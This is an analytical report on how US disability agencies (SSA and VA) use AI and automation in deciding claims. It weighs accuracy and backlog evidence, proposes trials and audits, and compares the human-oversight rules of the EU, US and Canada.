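A queue shrinks when an agency decides more claims than it receives, so a fall in applications can shrink it even if no one works faster. The drop of 440,000 averages 22,000 a month. In fiscal year 2025, SSA completed about 197,000 initial disability claims a month. At that pace, the queue would fall by 22,000 a month if only 175,000 people a month applied.

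AI could have helped shorten the queue only through tools that reduce the work on each claim. Quick Disability Determinations, the model that picks out likely approvals, mainly changes who waits. IMAGEN, the tool for reading medical evidence, could save time, but only some state caseworkers were using it in April 2025. Exchanging medical records electronically also saves time but does not need AI. The fall in the queue is therefore weak evidence that any of SSA's AI tools made decisions faster.

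### How VA arrives at its accuracy rate

VA's reviewers check a random sample of finished claims against a list of possible errors, and VA publishes two accuracy rates. The War Horse reported that in spring 2026, caseworkers had decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98%, and about 84% of whole claims.

The second rate is lower because one mistake spoils a whole claim. If a claim covers three conditions and each has a 94% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is:

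*0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83*

A veteran with many conditions is therefore more likely to receive a decision containing a mistake, even if VA handles each condition as well as it does for other veterans.

The published rate misses some errors. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits at VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), told NOTUS that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist, whereas her auditors look for any departure from law or policy and find more errors. For the year to February 2008, VA reported 87% accuracy, but VA OIG put the true figure at about 77%, meaning the monthly payment might be wrong in about 88,000 more claims. In a 2020 review of the same quality programme, VA OIG found deficiencies in about 55% of the claims it sampled, though a deficiency does not necessarily change the result.

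According to VA's 2008 description, *VBA Quality Assurance Program*, reviewers checked both whether the decision was right and whether VA had documented and explained it properly, but only the first check counted towards the accuracy rate. A correct award would therefore have counted as accurate even if the letter explaining it was useless.

Sampling can also distort the accuracy rate. GAO found in 2014 that VA reviewed the same number of claims from each regional office, regardless of workload, and did not adjust the national accuracy rate for the difference. Suppose a large office decides 90,000 claims with 80% accuracy and a small one decides 10,000 with 95% accuracy. Averaging the two rates gives 87.5%, but only 81.5% of the 100,000 decisions are right.

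VA revised its sampling in fiscal year 2015. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which handles the department's claims, said the new method would give estimates within 5% over 12 months of reviews, with 95% confidence. The national rate is probably more precise, because it draws on samples from many offices, but if the same margin applies to it, a change of four percentage points could be due to chance.

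### VA reports improvement, its staff report mistakes

VA credited automated tools with greater accuracy and record output in testimony covered by GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. VA's figures show that the share of claims without errors rose from a low of about 79% in 2024 to about 83% in August 2026.

A longer view makes it harder to credit the software:

| Period | Individual issues correct | Whole claims correct |
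|---|---|---|
| Archived January 2017 | 96% | 92% |
| Spring 2022 | About 97% | – |
| Low point, 2024 | About 90% | About 79% |
| Spring 2026 | About 94% | About 84% |

The 2017 figures come from VBA, and the 2022 figure from The War Horse. VA greatly expanded Automated Decision Support after spring 2022, just as accuracy began to fall, and the tool was still in use when accuracy recovered, so its use alone does not explain the recovery. VA's hiring of 10,000 caseworkers between 2021 and 2024 is a simpler explanation for both changes, since new staff make more mistakes at first and fewer as they gain experience. The software may still have kept accuracy from falling further.

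*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, makes the opposite claim. VA employees told Hogan that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can lead to errors and to delayed or denied benefits. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski had also heard from VA employees that claims technology was producing incorrect information.

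Caseworkers are well placed to describe how a tool fails because they see both the file and the summary. They are less able to judge how often it fails across the country, and they may remember the mistakes better than the hundreds of summaries that were fine. A mistake in a summary also does not always lead to a mistake in the decision, since the caseworker may correct it.

An office can make more errors even as its accuracy rate improves. If it decides 1,000 claims and gets 21% wrong, it makes 210 mistakes. If it later decides 1,300 in the same time and gets 17% wrong, it makes 221. Lawyers and appeal staff would see more bad decisions, while managers could truthfully report that accuracy had improved. The two sides may also count different things, as VA and its inspectors do.

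VA publishes one national rate that combines claims decided with and without the tool. It would have to publish separate rates for similar claims in each group before anyone could tell whether the tool helps.

### How accurate are people?

Software errors are hard to judge without comparing them to human errors, which are common. Before VA reduces a veteran's disability compensation, it must send a letter giving the reasons, the proposed payment and the date of the change, then allow 60 days for a reply. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that caseworkers made at least one error in about 9,300 of the 27,100 such cases that VA closed in 2024, or 34%. The estimate is based on a random sample of 229 cases.

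| Error | Estimated cases |
|---|---|
| Letter did not give the veteran due process | 4,000 |
| Summary sheet of the veteran's ratings not updated | 2,900 |
| Wrong start date for the change | 2,900 |
| Reduction proposed but never decided | 1,000 |

Some cases had more than one of these errors. About 4,000 cases, or 15% of the total, led to a wrong payment. The underpayments and overpayments totaled at least $16.9 million.

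Software might have prevented some of these mistakes. The inspectors blamed them partly on the lack of a standard system-generated letter for cases where VA corrects its own error. They also recommended an automated report to find proposals that nobody had followed up.

Caseworkers make mistakes in narrower areas too. Barrett (2026) reports in *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* that 17,900 cases between June 2024 and May 2025 each contained at least one error.

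Whether caseworkers' reductions or VA's automated survivors' grants were more accurate depends on what counts as an error. Nearly all the automated grants broke some rule, compared with 34% of the reductions. But only about 5% of the automated grants involved a wrong payment, compared with 15% of the reductions.

Neither comparison is fair. The software decided only the survivors' claims that met all its rules, so its cases were easier. Reducing a payment takes more steps than granting one, and some of the cases existed only because VA had already made a mistake. The inspectors also tested each group against the rules for its own benefit. The 34% also doesn't measure people working without software, because VA caseworkers use computer systems to write their letters and record their ratings.

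#### Judges who disagree

Social Security hearings give a different baseline, because some judges granted 10% of their cases and others 90%. If one judge from each group decided similar cases, they would disagree on at least 80% of them. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates would add up to at least 80% and average at least 40%.

Software with a 20% error rate would be much more accurate than these two extremes but might still be less accurate than a typical judge. Similar approval rates would not prove that judges were accurate either, because two judges who each approve half their cases could disagree about which cases to approve.

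Software can make decisions more consistent by giving every caseworker the same kind of summary. This makes decisions fairer if the summaries are good. If the summaries all leave out the same kind of evidence, caseworkers will agree more often but make the same mistakes.

### What is the right answer in a disability claim?

Quality reviewers can spot a wrong date or incorrectly added ratings more easily than an error of judgement, such as a mistaken finding that a claimant can sit for six hours a day. A tool that eliminated wrong dates would therefore raise the accuracy rate even if it did nothing to improve the judgements that decide most disability claims.

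Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told The War Horse that it would be better to count how many decisions are overturned or sent back on appeal. The advantage is that someone outside the original office looks at the claim. NOTUS reports that of more than 10,000 appeals to the federal court for veterans' claims in fiscal year 2025, 9,600 contained errors. But VA decided three million claims that year, about 300 for every appeal to the court, and veterans and their lawyers chose which ones to take there.

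Claimants don't appeal awards that are too generous, so if a tool led caseworkers to grant more doubtful claims, appeals would fall and the tool would appear to have improved accuracy. VA's Margarita Devlin told Congress that the appeal rate had held steady at around 11%. That is some reassurance, though poor refusal letters may also keep people from appealing.

Appeal staff also miss errors when they are short of time. A lawyer at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, VA's internal appeal body, told NOTUS that colleagues now send a case back after finding the first mistake instead of looking for others. In a survey commissioned by their union, 93% of the board's lawyers said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review.

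#### Testing a model against past decisions

Developers often judge a predictive model by how well it reproduces past decisions. Suppose an agency has 1,000 old claims, and caseworkers wrongly refused 100 of them because they gave too little weight to chronic pain. A model that copies every decision scores 100% and repeats all 100 mistakes, while a model that corrects only those mistakes scores 90%. An agency that chose between them by this score would pick the less accurate model.

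The agency could have experts decide the test cases again before using them. This costs more, and the experts may share the first caseworkers' habits, but they can at least consider the evidence on pain that those caseworkers neglected. GAO warns that AI's lack of transparency could make errors and misuse in disability claims difficult to detect, since even the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it works.

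### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial would separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed. VA could run one like this:

1. A computer randomly divides incoming claims into two groups. Caseworkers receive the evidence summary for one group and work without it on the other.
2. Both groups have the same mix of caseworkers, the same overtime and the same targets.
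3. Experienced caseworkers later decide a random sample from each group again. They read the full file but do not see the summary or the first decision, and do not know which group the claim was in.
4. Researchers compare wrongful denials and wrongful awards separately. They measure the wait until the claim is finally settled, including any appeal.

The second decisions do not have to be perfect. Suppose the true error rate is 17% without the software and 14% with it, and the experienced caseworkers are themselves wrong in 10% of cases, regardless of whether the first decision was right. They would disagree with the first decision whenever exactly one of the two was wrong:

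*without the software: (17% × 90%) + (83% × 10%) = 23.6%*

*with the software: (14% × 90%) + (86% × 10%) = 21.2%*

Both rates are too high, and the difference shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, but the better group still has the better rate. This works only if the experienced caseworkers make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, so they must not see the summary. If they relied on it too, they would repeat its omissions and count them as correct.

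VA would need about 4,700 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Deciding all 9,400 again, at four hours each, would take about 24 person-years. That is a lot of skilled work, but Automated Decision Support is part of a $485 million contract.

Measuring speed needs more care, because a caseworker who saves an hour on a claim with a summary may spend it on a claim without one. Both groups of claims then get faster, and the trial shows no difference. VA could avoid this by giving the tool to some teams and not others, though it would then need more claims, because members of a team tend to work alike. It would also have to keep each claim with one team. GAO reports that several regional offices can work on the same claim under VA's National Work Queue, so a slow office can make a fast one look slower.

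Some veterans in the trial would wait longer because their caseworkers had no summary. But VA introduced the summary tool one group of conditions at a time, so many veterans waited without it anyway. Choosing at random who got it first would have done them little extra harm. The trial would also directly help some participants, because VA could correct the wrongful denials that the second decisions revealed.

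## What makes human review effective, and what do AI rules require of it?

Reviewers can catch mistakes only if they have time, access to the original evidence and the power to change a result. An agency also has to measure how many mistakes they catch, or it cannot know whether the review works. AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Canada require human oversight of much of the software that helps decide benefit claims. None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per claim, so an agency can comply even if its reviewers catch few mistakes.

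### The EU AI Act: which tools are high-risk?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The preamble mentions social security benefits and protection in illness and old age, so this category covers pensions and disability benefits. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers and the agencies that use them have extra duties.

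A high-risk AI system keeps that classification even if a caseworker makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

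- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people in the GDPR's sense.

Applied to the software that benefit agencies use, these rules suggest the following:

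| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing documents | Usually not | Narrow procedural task |
| Choosing which caseworker gets a claim | No | Does not evaluate eligibility |
| Evidence summary | Probably | Shapes how the caseworker examines the claim |
| Triage by likely success | Probably | Estimates eligibility by profiling the claimant |
| Fraud risk score for people on benefits | Probably | Profiles people to question their entitlement |
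| Granting or refusing a claim | Yes | Annex III lists it |

The second row follows a European Commission example, which places software that only recommends who should assess an application outside the benefits category. Triage by likely success is harder to classify. A model that predicts whether Joan Petrak will win her claim is estimating her eligibility, even though the agency could argue that it uses the estimate only to order the queue.

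Evidence summaries are the most important borderline case. Under the draft guidelines, a preparatory tool does not qualify for the exemption if its output materially influences the examination of an individual case, and their example is an application for public benefits. A summary that a caseworker reads instead of 1,000 pages clearly has that influence, even though a developer could call it preparatory because the caseworker still assesses the claim.

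The Commission would also treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision. A supplier could not split a product into indexing, search and summary modules and claim an exemption for each. Indexing software that only files incoming post, and that an agency could replace without changing the other systems, would remain exempt.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were a draft for consultation until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. National authorities and courts may read the AI Act differently.

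A developer that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the database entry and removed the summary of those reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. However, a claimant's lawyer who looks up a summary tool in the database will see which exemption the developer relied on but not the reasons for it.

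### What the Act requires, and when

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone does not remove the bias, so the agency's duties matter more.

Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An Arkansas nurse who could not add hours to a care plan would have lacked that authority. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe their arrangements for human oversight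 in the assessment.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems already in service before that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. An agency that introduces a summary tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for 32 months before the high-risk rules apply, while one that waits until January 2028 must comply at once, so agencies have an incentive to introduce tools before the deadline.

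The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applies. Agencies must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For benefit claims, this goes further than the GDPR because it applies even when a caseworker made the decision. If an agency refused Joan's claim after a caseworker relied on an AI summary, she could ask how the summary affected the decision.

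Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 because the July regulation did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether claimants can use the right to an explanation before then. They also have to ask for the explanation, and the duty to tell people about the software starts only in December 2027.

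### The United States: "a principal basis"

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people. As in the EU, human oversight does not change the classification. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility or detecting fraud.

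Agencies must do seven things before or while they use high-impact AI:

1. Test it in advance.
2. Assess its impact, with comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop it.
3. Monitor it for harm and for changes in performance.
4. Train the people who use it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
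7. Let users and the public comment on it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

The phrase "a principal basis" is open to dispute. If Joan's caseworker reads the summary and 60 pages of her records, SSA could say that the caseworker's own assessment was the basis for the refusal. But OMB wrote "a" principal basis, not "the", so a decision can have more than one. An official who decides that a benefits tool is not high-impact must at least explain that decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasoning.

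The Social Security Administration still cited the memorandum on its website in December 2026 and had published the strategy, compliance plan and inventory that OMB requires. VA's inventory grew from 40 AI uses in 2023 to 229 in 2024 and 367 in 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief scientist. VA has also reported that generative AI will be capable of "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. OMB would presume that use to be high-impact if caseworkers relied on the result.

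Agencies do not have to list everyday uses of commercial AI products separately, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an individual entry for any high-impact use. A general-purpose chatbot that caseworkers used to summarise medical files could therefore need its own entry. These documents help outsiders find out which tools exist, but not how many errors reviewers catch. That figure might appear in the impact assessments, which M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish.

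#### Software that follows written rules

OMB's memo M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the preamble to the AI Act contains a similar exclusion. The memo would therefore not cover VA's automated grants to survivors, even though nobody at VA checks them before the letter goes out. Neither the memo nor the Act would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

The exclusion can also apply to only part of a tool, because OMB's requirements cover only the parts of a system that rely on AI. If VA's Automated Decision Support used a trained model to find Walter Dunn's blood pressure readings and a written rule to mark his claim "Ready for Decision", the rule would be exempt, even though it is the part that can cause him to miss out on an examination.

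### Canada: four levels of impact

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rules-based systems. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects and the data. The score places the system at one of four levels, ranging from minor, easily reversed effects to very serious, permanent ones.

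Software may make the decision alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at specific points and make the final decision. The higher levels also have stricter rules on outside review and explaining refusals. These rules are more precise than a requirement for "suitable" oversight, because an auditor can look up a system's level and check whether a person made the decision.

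However, the department scores its own system, and good safeguards lower the score. A raw score of 55% would put a system at level III, but with enough safeguards the department can deduct 15%, which moves the system to level II. The department could then remove the human decision partly because its other precautions were good. That may be reasonable for a simple payment, but precautions such as privacy controls would not reveal that a medical report was missing.

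### Designing a review that catches mistakes

The order of work affects how independent a review is. If Joan's caseworker sees the software's summary only after writing down how long Joan can sit, any disagreement between the caseworker's note and the summary is a sign that one of them missed something. Green accepts that forming a view first could help. Doing this for every claim would mean reading the whole file without assistance, which would remove most of the time saved. An agency could instead do it for a random 5% of claims. If it handles 1,000 claims a week and each of the 50 sampled claims needs three extra hours, this would take 150 extra hours a week and show the agency how often the summary changes the result.

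The law students who did well with a model in the default judgment experiment had links to the source pages. Such links help reviewers catch wrong entries in a summary, but not omissions. If the summary of a 1,000-page file leaves out one important page, a caseworker who reads 50 random pages has a 5% chance of finding it. The caseworker would do better to spend that time looking for referrals and test orders with no matching report.

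#### A full reading before every refusal

Some tools highlight only evidence that supports an award. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) warns that caseworkers may treat the absence of such evidence as a reason to refuse. Requiring caseworkers to read the entire file before refusing a claim would counter this and concentrate the extra reading on the claims where a mistake hurts the claimant most.

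Requiring a full reading for every refusal would be expensive, because SSA refuses most initial claims. If 1.4 million refusals a year each took three more hours, caseworkers would need 4.2 million more hours, or about 2,600 person-years. A narrower rule would require a full reading only when the refusal depends on missing evidence, such as a specialist's findings, and not when the person earns too much to qualify.

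#### Overrides and planted errors

An agency can learn from an override log which results caseworkers reject and why, but only if somebody reads it. VA required reasons for overrides and then stopped routinely reviewing them. The log should also include accepted results. If software is wrong in 5% of claims and a caseworker accepts 400 results without an override, about 20 of those results were probably wrong. Asking caseworkers for a short reason in a random sample of accepted results would bring the effort of accepting a result closer to that of overriding one.

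An agency can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security services already do something similar when they show screeners false images of weapons. A benefit agency could mix closed claims into the ordinary queue, with a blood pressure reading removed from one summary and a wrong date added to another. It must block the letters from these test claims so that no planted error reaches a real person. Some test claims should contain no error, or caseworkers could score well by rejecting everything.

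If caseworkers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the agency can estimate their catch rate at 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 56% to 81%. At 40 minutes each, the 50 tests would take about 33 hours. Staff may resent being tested in secret, so the agency should tell them that tests happen and use the results to correct the software and the workload before it blames individuals. The results apply only to the kinds of error the agency plants, so a high catch rate for wrong dates is weak evidence that caseworkers would notice missing reports.

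#### Time and equal standards

An agency can use these tests to decide how much time caseworkers should have for each claim. If caseworkers catch 70% of planted errors when they have 40 minutes per claim and 45% when they have 24, managers can estimate how many more errors caseworkers would miss under a higher production target. Without such a test, managers would know only how many more claims were completed.

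Reviewers should check finished decisions against the same legal checklist, whether software or a caseworker made them. VA's separate, weaker checklist let defective letters pass for years. A common checklist adds little work and lets the agency compare the two kinds of decision. The agency can still add questions for one kind, such as whether the software read every document.

### How many decisions should an agency audit?

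Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no error is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to fall to 5% or less:

*0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

*n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.98 ≈ 148.3*

The agency therefore has to check 149 decisions. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Decisions to check |
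|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives a good approximation, such as 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150.

This assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, a 2% error rate looks like 1%, and they need to review 299 decisions. They also need a separate sample for each question. A sample of 149 grants and refusals together might contain only 50 refusals. If 2% of refusals were wrong, auditors would then have a 64% chance of finding a wrongful denial.

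Measuring an error rate requires checking more decisions than finding a single error does. One error among 149 decisions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, the agency would have to check roughly 750 decisions. At four hours a file, checking 149 takes about 600 hours and checking 750 takes 3,000. An agency needs the larger audit to support a claim that its software is 98% accurate.

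### Can an auditor use the published principles?

The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force proposed four principles for SSA's disability programmes:

1. Do not use AI to limit or impede the rights of applicants and beneficiaries.
2. Prioritise human decision-making in disability determinations.
3. Prevent, reduce and mitigate bias.
4. Improve fairness.

An auditor could test the task force's rule that AI should not be the "ultimate authority" for denying benefits, because a refusal that no person considered would break it. It is harder to test whether a caseworker exercised independent judgement. An auditor can check for the caseworker's signature, but a signature does not prove independent judgement. The task force quotes a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, against assuming that people can govern a system "simply by virtue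 of being human".

SSA lacks the data to measure bias because it has not collected information on race and ethnicity for decades. A research firm that SSA hired to examine Quick Disability Determinations found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the claims that the model sped up, most of which involved cancer, but it could not say conclusively whether the model was biased. Faster decisions for some claimants could count as an improvement or as unequal treatment, depending on what happens to everyone else's waiting time.

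The task force also proposed safeguards, including independent evaluation, continuous monitoring and outside oversight, and described its work as a foundation for more detailed policies. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into procedures. For human decision-making, one such procedure, which an auditor could check in an afternoon, might require caseworkers to find at least 80% of planted omissions in a quarterly test and the agency to suspend the summary tool if they fail twice.

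GAO's 2021 accountability framework comes closer to this. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions and procedures for each. An auditor can establish whether VA defined a performance measure, tested the software against it and recorded the results. The framework lets the agency choose the measure and the pass mark, so a tool with an easy target could pass.

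Setting no target at all is worse. Thomas recalls that VA developed its electronic claims system without goals for response times or user satisfaction, which made progress hard to measure. Even when findings are precise, agencies may not fully act on them. Of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on VA's disability programme since 2021, VA had fully carried out 28 by July 2026.

### Does careful review cancel the time saved?

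If a claim takes a caseworker six hours without software and four with it, but checking the summary properly takes another two, the software saves no working time. The National Academy of Social Insurance quotes a critic of heavy safeguards who warns of a "cascade of rigidity" and argues that avoiding all risk means standing still, which is also risky. Delay does real harm to someone waiting seven months for a disability decision.

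One reply is that the time staff spend working on a claim is different from the time the claimant waits. Software that orders a medical examination on the second day instead of the thirtieth can bring a decision forward by weeks, and two more hours of checking will not undo that. But the gain depends on having enough staff. Two more hours on each of three million claims would take 3,750 person-years, and the queue would grow without the people to do that work.

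Better first decisions can also save work later. The task force estimates that 48% of the initial refusals that claimants appeal eventually become awards. About 46% of refused claimants appeal, so roughly 220 of every 1,000 refusals are eventually reversed. Two extra hours of review on each of the 1,000 would add 2,000 hours of work. If every avoided appeal saved 30 hours of staff time, reviewers would have to prevent 67 of the 220 successful appeals, or about 30%, to make up for those hours. They could not prevent all 220, because some claimants win with new evidence or after their health gets worse. SSA funds both the state caseworkers and the hearings, so it would keep the savings. Claimants would gain more than the agency, since each avoided appeal could spare them many months without an income.

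If the review costs more than it saves even then, the agency can limit it to the claims where software is most likely to be wrong or a mistake would do most harm. It should not skip the review and still count the full saving. The task force considered it premature to assume that AI would make SSA's staff more productive. Jack Smalligan, one of its lead researchers, said in the National Academy of Social Insurance's press release *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* that, until it has safeguards in place, SSA should not cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap. If an agency expects software to save a third of its working hours and cuts a third of its caseworkers, none of the saved time is left for review.
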